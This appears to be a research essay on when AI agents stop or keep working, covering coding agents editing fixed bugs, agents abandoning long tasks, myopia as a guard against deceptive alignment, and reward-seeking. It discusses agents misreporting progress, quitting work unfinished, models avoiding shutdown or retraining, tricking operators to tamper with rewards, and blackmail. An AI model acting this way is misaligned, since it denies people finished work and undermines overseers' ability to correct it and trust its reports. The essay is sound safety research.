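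In those 28 runs, the agent may simply have done as it was told. The instruction was to fix the issue, with no mention of what to do if there was nothing to fix. On this reading, the agent's goal was to produce a patch, and it stopped once it had one. Its behaviour also looks like that of the rat in an outcome devaluation test that keeps pressing for food it no longer wants, but following the instruction is a simpler explanation. Gloaguen and colleagues favour a similar one. They point out that developers mostly train coding agents on tasks that require a change, and conclude that the problem is what the agent takes success to be. More thinking didn't help much. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 61.5% of runs at its lowest reasoning effort and 65.8% at its highest, a difference well within the margin of error.

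The edits themselves are mixed evidence. In 87.1% of the runs where Sonnet 4.6 edited the code after seeing only the bug report, it fixed a similar problem instead of the reported one, and some of those changes may have been worth making. In 47.1% of them, it made a change that had no effect on what the program did, which is harder to justify. However, a model assigned these labels, and when people labelled 50 of the runs themselves, they found that about a fifth of the model's labels were wrong. It was especially prone to wrongly labelling a change as useless.

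### Bugs that someone has half fixed

Allowing agents to change nothing seems to solve the problem, but it could work by making them more sensitive to whether the bug is gone or by making them more reluctant to edit anything. To test which, Gloaguen and colleagues took 150 tasks and applied unsuccessful patches from a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, so that the agent still needed to fix the bug.

Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code unchanged in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. Telling the agents they could leave the code unchanged raised these rates to 81.3% and 93.6%. So the instruction made them more reluctant to edit even when the work wasn't finished.

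Sonnet 4.6 edited the fixed code 35% of the time and the half-fixed code 29.3% of the time. GPT-5.4 mini edited them 39.5% and 22.7% of the time. Both agents edited the half-fixed code less often, but they would have edited it far more often if they had stopped because the bug was gone. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the half-fixed tasks were harder than average. GPT-5 nano had failed all of them, and Sonnet 4.6 solved only 27.3% of them when starting from the original code, compared with 72.0% of the full set of 200.

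The agents did respond to the state of the code, though. To solve 72.0% of the original bugs, Sonnet 4.6 must have edited the code in at least that share of runs, about twice as often as it edited fixed code. It could usually tell an untouched bug from a fixed one, but it couldn't reliably tell a bad fix from a good one. A failed patch may affect an agent rather as saccharin affects an animal, by supplying signs of relief while the need remains.

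A passing test for the bug is better evidence that the bug is gone than an entry in the change history, which only shows that somebody tried to fix it. Both signs seem to matter. Adding a test for the bug raised the share of fixed tasks that Sonnet 4.6 left alone from 65.0% to 72.7%. Removing the change history and making the agent set up the software itself lowered the share to 50.0%.

To test whether an agent stops because the bug is gone or because the history records a fix, an experimenter could make the history misleading. In some projects, the history would record a fix although the bug was still there. In others, the bug would be gone but the history would not record a fix. An agent that relied on the history would stop too soon in the broken projects and edit the working ones.

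To test whether agents treat the request as a demand for a change, an experimenter would need to phrase it as a result, such as "dates should parse correctly", instead of asking for a fix, and show every agent an accurate test result before it acted. If agents still edited working code, it wouldn't be because they were misinformed or had been told to change something, so habit would be a much stronger explanation.

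### Extra code in a patch that works

Agents also write unnecessary code when there is a real bug to fix. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful runs by 18 models. They split each patch into blocks of changed lines, removed one block at a time and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it.

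On SWE-bench Verified, the source of Gloaguen and colleagues' 200 bug reports, an average of 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded. The same test found about 14% unneeded in human developers' patches for the same bugs. On a set of longer tasks, the figures were about 20% for agents and 21% for developers. However, on a second test that also checks how the program behaves, agents did worse than developers on SWE-bench Verified, by 4.5 percentage points.

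The 11% and the 35–65% measure different things. The 11% is a share of code blocks in patches that fixed something, while the 35–65% is the share of tasks in which an agent changed code that needed no change. An agent can write more code than a fix needs and still stop as soon as the fix works.

Models do usually seem to stop because the goal is met. Goel and colleagues traced 83% of the unneeded code to the steps in which the agent wrote the fix and only 11% to later revisions, where much of it should appear if agents carried on after succeeding. Stopping agents earlier raised the share of needed code only from 70% to 71% in the patches they tested. The agents wrote too much code in the fix itself, which is a different problem from continuing after the goal was met.

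### Stopping with most of the work undone

The opposite test is whether an agent keeps going when there is obviously more to do. For *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) built 1,050 office and industrial tasks, each made up of many smaller goals, such as publishing a set of linked documents or rearranging bookings after an airline withdraws a service. They measured a task's size by the number of tokens a scripted solution exchanged with its tools, which ranged from about 64,000 or fewer to about a million. Agents could make more tool calls than the script had needed, so running out of calls was rarely the problem.

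The five models completed an average of 90.4% of the goals in the smallest tasks and 46.8% in the largest. Of the 2,826 failed runs, 2,558 ended when the model submitted a final answer, while 169 used up their tool calls. On the smallest tasks, models submitted 2.4% of the failed final answers that the researchers could measure with less than a quarter of the goals complete and more than half the tool calls unused. On the largest tasks, they submitted 54.0% of them that early.

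Two models stood out. These are the medians for their failed final answers:

| Model and task size | Goals completed | Tool calls unused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 64,000 tokens | 66.7% | 18.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 1 million tokens | 1.2% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 64,000 tokens | 66.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 1 million tokens | 17.1% | 53.9% |

On the largest tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash typically stopped after doing almost none of what it was asked to do, so it is hard to see this as satiation.

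It is also hard to believe that a model would think it had finished at that point. The harness prompted each model to confirm before ending the task. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a final answer after completing 11 of 81 pages and using 172 of its 1,715 tool calls. When prompted to confirm, it submitted again without doing any more work.

However, the rules allowed a model to end a task incomplete if it said what was unfinished and why, so in some of these runs the model may have given up. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, an agent may drop a goal it believes is impossible, and a model might judge that it could never get through 81 pages. It may also have treated the request as a demand for some visible progress and stopped when it had some to show, although it had been told that a final answer was not a progress update.

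Memory errors could also make an agent stop early. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4, and found that planning and memory errors came to dominate as tasks grew longer. An agent that lost track of the remaining pages could stop because it believed it had met its goal.

The final answers are a good place to look for the difference. A model that wrote that 70 pages remained would have known its goal was unmet, while one that reported all 81 pages as published would have misjudged its progress or lied about it. Checking such claims against the record should be more reliable than asking a model to diagnose the whole run. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 was only about 18% accurate at working out unaided how agents had failed.

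A stronger test would be to intervene when agents try to stop. The harness would give some agents an accurate list of the goals still unmet and ask others only whether they were sure they had finished. If agents resumed work after seeing the list but not after being asked the question, they had probably lost track of what remained. If they stopped even after seeing the list, misjudging what remained couldn't explain it, and the experimenter could then ask whether they thought the remaining goals were impossible.

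### The effect of the harness

Liu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 finance tasks in Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding agents. It completed 42 of them, compared with 9 in the main experiment's harness, and failed final answers fell from 38 to 8.

This is a large change for the same model on the same tasks, but Codex also gave the model more direct access to the tools, managed long conversations differently and connected to the model by another route. The finance tasks also weren't the ones GPT-5.6 Sol tended to abandon. In the main experiment, it completed 85.8% of the goals in the largest finance tasks but fully completed none of those tasks. Codex may have helped it get the last details right, but we don't know whether Codex would have kept it going past page 11 of 81.

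Long tasks don't make every model quit, either. Grok 4.6 fully completed 52.4% of the largest tasks in the main harness. In one of them, it arranged all 256 bookings over 3,571 tool calls, with 170 errors.

The type of limit matters too. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 46 long computing tasks with a 90-minute limit. It awarded partial credit and counted a task as solved if it scored at least 0.95 out of 1. Of the 660 unsolved runs it classified, 79% ended because time ran out while the agent was still working, and 19% because the agent chose to stop. In *SkillHorizon*, about 90% of the failed runs ended with a final answer. The tasks and most of the models were different, but a time limit also cuts off slow agents that might have quit later, so neither figure is a natural rate of giving up.

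Li and colleagues looked more closely at the 124 runs in which the agent chose to stop. They call 14 of these false finishes because the agent had scored at least 0.75 and stopped with plenty of time left. Seven models stopped on the same legal task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left.

Misjudgement explains the false finishes well. On many tasks, the tests an agent could see covered only simple examples and file formats, while most of the credit depended on hidden tests with harder cases. An agent could fix every problem it saw and reasonably conclude that it was done. Seven models stopped at nearly the same point, which suggests that the work looked finished there. Li and colleagues blame poor self-checking, meaning that the agents failed to find out whether they had met the goal. This failure doesn't show that the agents would have stopped if they had known the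 work was unfinished.

The other 110 voluntary exits are more varied. Kimi K2.6's exits in this group had an average score of 0.11, which looks more like giving up on a task than believing it was complete. Revealing the hidden test results when an agent tries to stop would help distinguish the two here too, because an agent that had only misjudged its work should return to it.

### Stopping because space seems to be running out

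A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and long tasks can fill it. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers at Cognition, an AI company, had seen Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut corners or leave tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was running out of space, even when it had plenty left. They called this "context anxiety".

Anthropic saw the same problem while building a harness for long programming jobs. Summarizing the earlier conversation to free up space was not enough to fix it. Starting a fresh copy of the model with notes from the previous one worked better. Claude Opus 4.5, the next model the company used for this work, largely lacked the problem. Neither account gives figures.

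Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) measured something similar in *Lost in Context*, using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, so the working quickly gets longer as disks are added. The researchers gave six models puzzles that needed between 7 and 4,095 moves, all within the models' limits. They then had a panel of other models look for attempts in which the model gave up and said the task was too much for it.

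Such attempts accounted for 73.4% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66.3% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 10.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 5.1% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The low figure for Sonnet 4.5, the model that made the problem well known, suggests that the behavior depends on the task or the harness as well as the model. Training a model on correct solutions that contained no such worries made the worries less than half as common, so at least some of the quitting was not due to a fixed limit on the model's abilities.

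Models that expressed this worry overestimated the length of their answers in tokens by about 24%, while the others underestimated it by about 19%. This fits the idea that models stop because they expect to run out of space. But Igbinedion and colleagues asked for the estimates after the models had answered, so a model that had just called a task too long may have given a high estimate to match.

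A model that stops because it misjudges how much space it has left is responding to something other than success, but it isn't necessarily indifferent to the goal. Someone who wrongly thinks a library is about to close will sensibly pack up with a chapter unread, even if they want to finish it. The model may also be stopping for some other reason and mention running out of space only because that is a plausible thing to write.

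To separate these explanations, an experimenter could copy an agent partway through a task, then tell one copy that it had plenty of context space left and the other that it had little. Both would have the same text so far, unfinished work and real limit. If only the copy told it had little space wrapped up early, its belief about space would be the cause. Anthropic's fresh starts come close to this test, but they also removed most of the old text, which could itself affect the result because models tend to lose coherence as their context fills.

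Models can show signs of concern about space without quitting. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) tested models with a tool for condensing their own working text. Without advice on when to use it, Claude Opus typically did so after filling just 16% of its allowance. Condensing early makes room to continue working, and the paper suggests that the models may have learned to do it from training that rewards short contexts.

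A real shortage of space also can't explain the run that ended after 11 of 81 pages. The harness would have condensed the conversation at an estimated 200,000 tokens, well below the 480,000 that GPT-5.6 Sol could take in, and it hadn't yet done so. The model might still have underestimated how much space was left.

### Carrying on after the final answer

There is much less evidence on whether models try to continue after declaring a task complete. Bi and colleagues count this as a type of agent failure called "termination miss", which covers any steps an agent takes after its task is complete. They built their own collection of failures by inserting faults into successful runs, so we can't use it to estimate how often agents make this mistake on their own.

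Most harnesses would also hide any tendency to keep working, because they give the model no opportunity to act after its final answer. A model that would have made ten more edits looks the same as one that had no further use for its tools.

An experimenter could find out by letting a model finish a job, confirming with hidden tests that it had succeeded, and then calling it again with its tools still available. The new call would include a neutral message such as "You may continue or stop." If the model kept editing the finished work, it might have taken that message as another request, so the experimenter would need to repeat the experiment and tell the model plainly that no reply or further change was expected.

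## Does the end of an episode limit what an agent cares about?

A model might do nothing after its final answer because it has reached its goal, which would be satiation. It might also do nothing because it gives no weight to anything that happens after the answer, whether or not it succeeded. That would be myopia, which some researchers want to build into AI systems as a safety measure.

Satiation depends on what the agent has achieved, while myopia depends on a boundary. In the textbook case the boundary falls after the next reward, but it can also fall later, for example at the end of the episode. An agent can have either property without the other:

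| Example | Can it be sated? | Is it myopic? |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant books a hall for next year's conference and stops once the venue confirms | Yes | No |
| A game-playing agent collects coins until the last second of a ten-minute game and gives no weight to the next game | No | Yes |
| A coding agent stops when the tests pass and gives no weight to whether they still pass tomorrow | Yes | Yes |
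| An agent tries to collect as many coins as it can over all time | No | No |

The difference shows when an agent fails. The assistant still has a reason to act tomorrow if the venue never replies, but the coding agent has none once it runs out of time, even if a test is still failing.

### Why anyone would want a myopic agent

An advanced AI model might behave well in training only so that its developers deploy it, and then pursue an aim they would have trained out of it. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger describe deception in *Open Problems with Myopia* as giving up reward now for more reward later. An agent that gave no weight to later reward would seem to have no reason to do this.

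Xu and Hubinger use a toy example in which pressing a button gives an agent 1 point in the current episode and takes away 10 points in the next. An agent that weighs both episodes leaves the button alone, because pressing it loses 9 points overall, while a myopic agent presses it. In this example, leaving the button alone stands for deception, because the agent sacrifices something now for a later benefit, so Xu and Hubinger want an agent that reliably presses it.

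Even an agent that cares only about its own episode might not press it if the agents in successive episodes all reason alike. An agent that presses can infer that its predecessor probably pressed too, which leaves it with 1 − 10 = −9 points, while an agent that refrains can infer that its predecessor probably refrained, which leaves it with 0. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is good reasoning, since the agent can't change what its predecessor did. A commenter on the post expects policy-gradient training, a common family of methods that make rewarded actions more likely, to discourage this reasoning, because pressing earns 1 more point than refraining whatever the predecessor did.

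An agent might also refrain from pressing because it doesn't know which step it is on. Suppose pressing takes 10 points from every agent past step 1,000, and the agent thinks it has probability p of already being past that step. Its expected gain from pressing is then 1 − 10p points, so it should refrain if p is above 10%. A model that can't tell training from deployment faces a similar choice.

Myopia also doesn't determine what the agent wants before the boundary. Xu and Hubinger point out that an agent could myopically pursue the goal of not pressing the button. In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith warns that a model that wants reward only in the current episode may still try to take control of the process that assigns it. Moving the boundary closer might help. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that an agent optimizing the return on a single action might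 be less likely to take over than one optimizing a whole episode, but just as useful in typical cases.

### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed an agent whose episodes have a physical boundary. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. When the operator presses a button to leave, the agent receives 0 for every remaining step, and the episode ends before the door opens.

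The agent chooses its actions to maximize reward in the current episode. It can affect the world outside the room only through the operator, who can't act there until the episode's rewards are final. Gaining power outside the room therefore wouldn't increase the agent's reward for that episode.

This agent is myopic but not sated, because it would take more reward at every step if it could. It also has a reason to keep the operator in the room, since it loses the remaining rewards if the operator leaves early. A time limit ensures the episode eventually ends.

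The design could fail if the agent misunderstood where its reward came from. It might suspect that its reward was whatever number was finally stored in the computer's memory, which someone could change after the door opened. It might then try to trick the operator into arranging the change. If nobody had ever tampered with the memory, this theory would fit the agent's experience just as well as the correct one.

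Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favor theories that need little memory to predict events during an episode. A theory that needs ℓ units of memory starts with a weight proportional to β<sup>ℓ</sup>, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, ten extra units make the starting weight about a thousand times smaller. In a theory where only the room affects the current rewards, events outside the room can be computed after the episode ends. A theory in which outside events also affect those rewards should need more memory, because those events have to be tracked during the episode.

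The guarantee rests on this last step, which Cohen and colleagues call the Space Requirements Assumption. It holds that any sufficiently accurate theory needs more memory than the true theory if it makes the current rewards depend on the agent's effects outside the room. Given this assumption, they prove that a severe enough memory penalty makes it almost certain that the agent will eventually settle permanently on harmless theories. As support, they report that among the better programs on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard, memory use rose with the size of the environment. This is only slight evidence, because the assumption is about theories of the whole world.

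The proof also doesn't cover how the agent behaves before it settles. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that it would learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. Nobody could run the algorithm as written, because it has to consider an enormous range of theories, including a correct one.

They also consider blackmail. An agent that doesn't care about the outside world could threaten to harm it unless the operator gave a high reward. They don't think this is extremely dangerous, because the agent could carry out its threat only through the operator, who could leave and do nothing.

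### The period that training rewards

Most AI training doesn't take place in a sealed room, so a developer can be wrong about where an episode ends. Carlsmith distinguishes between "intuitive" and "incentivized" episodes. The intuitive episode is the natural unit a designer has in mind, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the period over which training directly penalizes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions.

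The rewarded episode can't be longer than training. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, no update to the model can depend on anything that happens later, so the rewarded episode lasts at most six months. Within that limit, it can be much longer than the designer's episode.

Training may encourage a language model, for example, to look beyond the next token even if the developer treats each token prediction as an episode. The model's internal work at one position can also help it predict later tokens, and Carlsmith thinks training rewards this.

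Selection between models can also extend the rewarded episode. Carlsmith imagines a developer who trains 1,000 agents to play the video game StarCraft, has each play 100 games, and keeps the one that does best in the last game. Agents that sacrificed early games to do better in the last would have an advantage, even if the developer called each game a separate episode. He adds that this kind of selection may be much weaker than direct updates during training.

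### Learners that affect their own next episode

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether simple learners would give up reward in one round to gain more in the next. Each agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self, with rewards that depended on its last move and its current one:

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
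|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected last round | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the agent's reward in the current round but lowers its reward in the next round by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages about −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so the agent was supposed to ignore the next round and defect. Its policy was a single number, the probability of defecting, and the agent couldn't see its previous move.

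REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, almost always learned to defect, as intended. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of these populations learned to cooperate, especially large ones with frequent replacements. The rewards had not changed, and each agent still learned with a discount factor of 0.

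Krueger and colleagues suggest two reasons why the outer loop can produce cooperation. First, it can evaluate agents over several rounds, long enough for cooperation to increase their reward. Second, it can favor cooperators even when it evaluates only one round, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round and is receiving the benefit. To test the first reason, they tried a different outer loop that added up each agent's reward over an interval. It produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one round.

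The researchers looked for the second effect in Q-learning, which here kept a running average of the reward from each move. With no outer loop, agents learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs when the researchers gave them an artificial memory of defecting twice in a row and a first round that treated them as having just cooperated. Without that start, they always learned to defect.

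The Q-learning agents didn't need to plan ahead to cooperate. When an agent that had been cooperating began to defect, its first defection earned 0.5, but each one after that earned −0.5. In effect, the algorithm counted each loss against the current move, although the previous move had caused it. The average for defecting therefore fell, which pushed the agent back toward cooperating.

The researchers mostly prevented cooperation by rotating agents through different copies of the game, so that the benefit of one agent's cooperation went to another. In a more realistic simulation, a system recommended news articles, and users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. Adding an outer loop made the system better at predicting clicks, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. Rotating the systems didn't noticeably reduce this drift.

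These results show that the rewarded episode can be longer than a designer intended, even with a discount factor of 0. They are much weaker evidence of what an agent cares about, because an agent that is just one probability can't represent a goal. Developers who train several versions of a model and keep the best one also apply an outer loop, though a far weaker one than in these experiments.

Researchers have also studied a related question, whether language models act on beliefs about what will earn them reward, which OpenAI calls reward-seeking. OpenAI notes that a model might want a grader's approval for its own sake or as a way to gain influence later. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* distinguishes models that want reward in the current episode from models that want it for every copy with the same weights. In *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*,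 researchers at Apollo Research ask whether reward-seeking models are harder to align. They are most concerned about models that please their overseers now to achieve something later.

Evidence that a model seeks reward wouldn't by itself show how far ahead it looks. A test closer to Krueger and colleagues' would let a language model lower its score on one task to raise its score on the next, and measure whether training made it do so more often.

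### When the reset is incomplete

In some training environments, the agent starts over after each episode. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents learning in Craftax, a video game used for research. The episode ends as soon as the agent reaches its selected goal. Its inventory, health and location then reset, and only the changes to its policy remain.

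This is harder to arrange on a real phone. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) train agents to use apps on Android devices in the cloud. A complete reset takes several minutes, so after most episodes the system only returns to the home screen. Files and copied text can remain for the next episode, and the system can't undo anything the agent has posted on social media.

Beechey and colleagues see these leftovers as useful practice for the real world. They still fully reset the devices occasionally, because leftovers could make some tasks trivial. An agent told to create a file, for example, might find that an earlier episode had already created it. It would be in the same position as the coding agents whose bugs someone had already fixed.

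The system can also make the agent clean up. A task can have a setup phase, a main phase and a final phase in which the agent restores the phone, for instance by deleting a file it made. The agent must complete each phase before starting the next, so doing what the user asked no longer finishes the task.

When a reset is incomplete, one episode can affect the next, but training doesn't necessarily reward an agent for preparing for it. Suppose an agent takes a few steps to copy an address that the next task will need. The next task becomes easier, but if training credits the resulting reward only to actions in that later episode, it doesn't reinforce the copying. Agents trained with REINFORCE learned to defect under similar conditions. Selection could still favor preparation if developers also chose the model that did best over many episodes, and an agent that kept its memory between tasks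 could pass on much more.

Beechey and colleagues tested whether their system could train agents reliably, not whether agents prepare for later episodes. To test the second question, an experimenter could train one group of agents with complete resets and another with incomplete resets, then give both groups a chance to improve performance on a later task by doing worse on the current one.

### "Solve this math problem"

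Even if every reset were complete, a model could still have a beyond-episode goal, a goal about what happens after the period that training rewards. Xu and Hubinger distinguish myopic training, in which later consequences don't affect the reward, from myopic cognition, in which the agent itself doesn't care about them. The safety argument requires myopic cognition, and they warn that myopic training may not produce it.

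Carlsmith gives the example of a model that gets five minutes to solve each math problem. It might learn the goal "solve the math problem I've been given", which has no time limit. When the five minutes are up, the model can no longer work on the problem, but it may still have the goal of getting it solved. Carlsmith argues that goals don't come with time limits by default, and that developers would have to do extra work to add one. Natural selection is again a loose precedent, since it has run for only a few billion years, yet some people try to influence events a trillion years from now.

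A model that did learn a time limit might measure it differently from its developers. For example, it could learn to finish within a certain number of tokens or clicks. If a user then took a week to reply, that week would not count toward the model's limit.

The opposing argument is that training gives a model no direct reason to care about later periods, and penalizes it whenever caring about them lowers its current reward. In Carlsmith's example, a model has five minutes to solve a problem. It might calculate that the problem is more likely to be solved eventually if it spends that time writing an impassioned letter asking the world to solve it within a century. The model would then earn no reward for the problem, and training would make such letters less likely.

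Developers could also create these conflicts on purpose. For example, they could give a coin-collecting model the chance to give up some coins now for more after the episode, and train it to refuse. Carlsmith thinks this would work best before the model understands that it is in training. Once it understands, a model whose goal was to collect coins over all time might refuse the offer to avoid being changed.

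The opposing argument shows that training doesn't directly create goals that extend beyond the episode, but not that training removes them. A model whose goal is to have the problem solved at any time and a model whose goal is to have it solved within five minutes will usually both work on the problem. Training can distinguish between them only when their goals lead to different actions, which rarely happens on ordinary math problems. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the general point that the same behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment if the motivations behind it differ.

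Some goals stay within an episode without having a time limit. Carlsmith describes a model that cares only whether its answer is honest. Once it has answered, later events make no difference to that goal.

Satiation can also keep a model from pursuing a goal past the end of an episode. If the model solves the math problem in three minutes and is satisfied with its answer, it has nothing left to pursue, even if its goal has no time limit. The missing limit matters if time runs out first, or if the model keeps doubting its answer, as the enchanted broom doubted that its cauldron was full. It also matters before the model succeeds, because the model could have a reason to avoid being shut down until someone solves the problem. A goal such as collecting coins over all time can never be satisfied, so only myopia would limit it.

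### Is myopic training worth the cost?

In myopic training, a supervisor scores each action without waiting to see its results. *MONA* (2025) describes an approval-based version of this method. AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that the safety benefits of myopic training outweigh its drawbacks.

The drawback is that the supervisor has to know in advance which actions will work. Rewarding a Go program for winning is easy, but scoring each move is much harder because the supervisor would have to understand the game better than the program does. Defenders reply that someone has to predict the effects of some plans anyway, because nobody can wait a century to see how those plans turn out. They would rather trust a supervisor with AI assistance to make these predictions than the agent in training.

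Ngo also argues that myopic training doesn't stop an agent from planning ahead. Suppose a supervisor scores each line of a proof by how likely it is to lead to a solution. A model trained only to maximize the score for its next line would still benefit from working out where that line leads.

This can be stated exactly. Let M(s, a) be the supervisor's score for action a in state s, and let s′ be the state that follows. An ordinary, far-sighted agent with discount factor γ has the same best actions as the myopic one if its reward is:

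R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max<sub>a′</sub> M(s′, a′)

Suppose a line of proof scores 5, the best line that could follow it scores 4, and γ is 0.9. The far-sighted agent's reward is then 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. Adding the discounted value of the next line, 3.6, brings the total back to 5, the original score. The same planning can therefore help both agents, provided neither can tamper with its scores.

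Myopic training might not prevent manipulation either. Ngo imagines an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda in favor of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book, and the predicted propaganda might be persuasive enough to raise that paragraph's score. Xu and Hubinger, in their version of the example, note that a supervisor who didn't see the propaganda would be safer from it but worse at judging the novel.

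The main reply is that mistakes in approval are less dangerous than mistakes in reward. A small error in a reward for outcomes can make a disastrous plan the best one available, whereas a supervisor who scores actions would have to approve of the disastrous steps. Someone watching the boat-racing agent, for example, would not have approved of steering in circles. Ngo answers that a supervisor who noticed the problem could also correct the reward. Either way, the reply supports myopic training as a source of better feedback, not as a way to produce myopic cognition.

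Another reply is to score the agent by how closely it imitates what the supervisor would have done. The agent would then gain nothing by manipulating the supervisor, because its score wouldn't depend on the results of its actions. However, if the supervisor plans years ahead, the agent may have to learn to do the same in order to imitate the supervisor well.

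## Do longer tasks and outcome-based reward weaken stopping?

Developers mostly train coding agents with outcome-based reward, which depends only on the final result, unlike the scores in myopic training. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that a language model ends its own response. Training that changes the model can therefore also change how long its episodes last.

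### Why giving up earns nothing

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt. Its chance of succeeding within n attempts is 1 − 0.98<sup>n</sup>, which is 9.6% for an agent that quits after 5 attempts and 86.7% for one that makes up to 100. If a success earns a reward of 1 and attempts carry no penalty, the persistent agent earns about nine times as much reward on average, so training favours it.

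If a task is impossible, an agent that gives up after 5 tries gets the same reward of 0 as one that makes 100. A common way of training language models compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that got more reward than the rest. When every attempt gets 0, none is reinforced, so training doesn't favor giving up sooner. *Bench2Robust* (2026), a method for training agents to recover from failures, reports that without partial credit, every attempt got the same reward on 38% of its training tasks. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) makes a similar point about search agents, which don't learn when to decline to answer if they are rewarded only for success. An agent's behavior on impossible tasks therefore depends largely on what it learned from possible ones, where persistence was rewarded.

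Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*. At each step in their model of reasoning, a system can try to make progress, idle or stop. Each try succeeds with probability p, and solving the problem takes K successes. According to their theorem, if reward comes only from solving the problem, no policy that stops after a finite number of steps on average is optimal.

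This claim is too strong. A system that can tell when it has K successes can stop as soon as it reaches them. It is certain to get there eventually, and it needs K/p tries on average, or 50 for the task above. The proof excludes this case because it assumes that the decision to stop doesn't depend on how the tries turned out. The theorem holds for a system that can't tell whether it has succeeded, because one more try always improves its chances slightly, as one more bucket did for the enchanted broom.

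If extra steps don't reduce the reward, even an agent that knows it has succeeded loses nothing by continuing. To measure how much unnecessary work models do, Zhai and colleagues cut 1,880 correct solutions short at different points and made the models answer from what was left. On average, the models could have dropped 61–93% of their steps, depending on the model and the test, and still answered correctly. When GPT-4o mini answered from the same shortened text, the range was 31–60%. Often the first step was enough, which suggests that many of the problems were easy for these models.

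Training may even encourage the extra work. The reward for a correct answer normally applies to the whole attempt, so it also reinforces whatever the model wrote after the answer first appeared. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that successful attempts can contain more overthinking than failed attempts at the same problem. A model could therefore learn to continue after succeeding, which would weaken something like satiation as well as the model's tendency to give up.

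### What changes when attempts cost something

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are impossible, it can't tell which, and each attempt at a possible task has a 2% chance of success. Each failure makes it more likely that the current task is impossible. After 55 failures, the chance that the task is possible has fallen from 50% to just under 25%, so another attempt has slightly less than a 0.5% chance of success. If success earns a reward of 1 and each attempt subtracts 0.005 from the reward, the next attempt is no longer worth making.

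| Cost of each attempt | When the agent does best to give up | Possible tasks it abandons |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | None |
| 0.001 | After 146 failures | 5% |
| 0.005 | After 55 failures | 33% |
| 0.005, charged only if the agent succeeds | After 199 failures | 2% |

A larger penalty for continuing makes the agent leave impossible tasks sooner, but it also makes the agent abandon more of the possible ones. If the penalty applies only when the agent succeeds, the agent has a reason to keep trying until the penalty would cancel the reward for success, however hopeless the task seems.

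Developers use both kinds of length penalty. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes the simplest, which subtracts a small amount for every token whether or not the attempt succeeds, and criticises it for penalising useful reasoning as much as padding. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes another common formula, which gives a correct answer 1 minus a small multiple of its length and a wrong answer 0, so length lowers the reward only when the answer is correct.

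Some recent methods deliberately avoid penalising failed attempts for their length. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a small coding agent, gives a successful attempt a reward of 1 if it uses up to N tokens, and 1 − α ln(n/N) if it uses a larger number, n. If α were 0.1, a success that used ten times its allowance would earn about 0.77. An agent that solves the task but reaches a limit before finishing earns 0.5. The agent therefore has a reason to finish promptly once the work is done, but no reason to give up. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) penalises only successful attempts that are long compared with the other best attempts at the same task, and only if at least a quarter of all attempts share the top score.

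Applying a penalty more widely can lower an agent's success rate. In a comparison run, *Beyond the Verdict* applied a penalty continuously, and the agent's median number of turns fell from 10 to 7 and its success rate from 62.3% to 59.1%. In *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026), a length penalty cut a search agent's average from 5.41 turns to 4.66 and its success rate from 29.5% to 22.6%. But one version of that paper's own method shortened runs without lowering the success rate, averaging 4.93 turns and succeeding 29.6% of the time.

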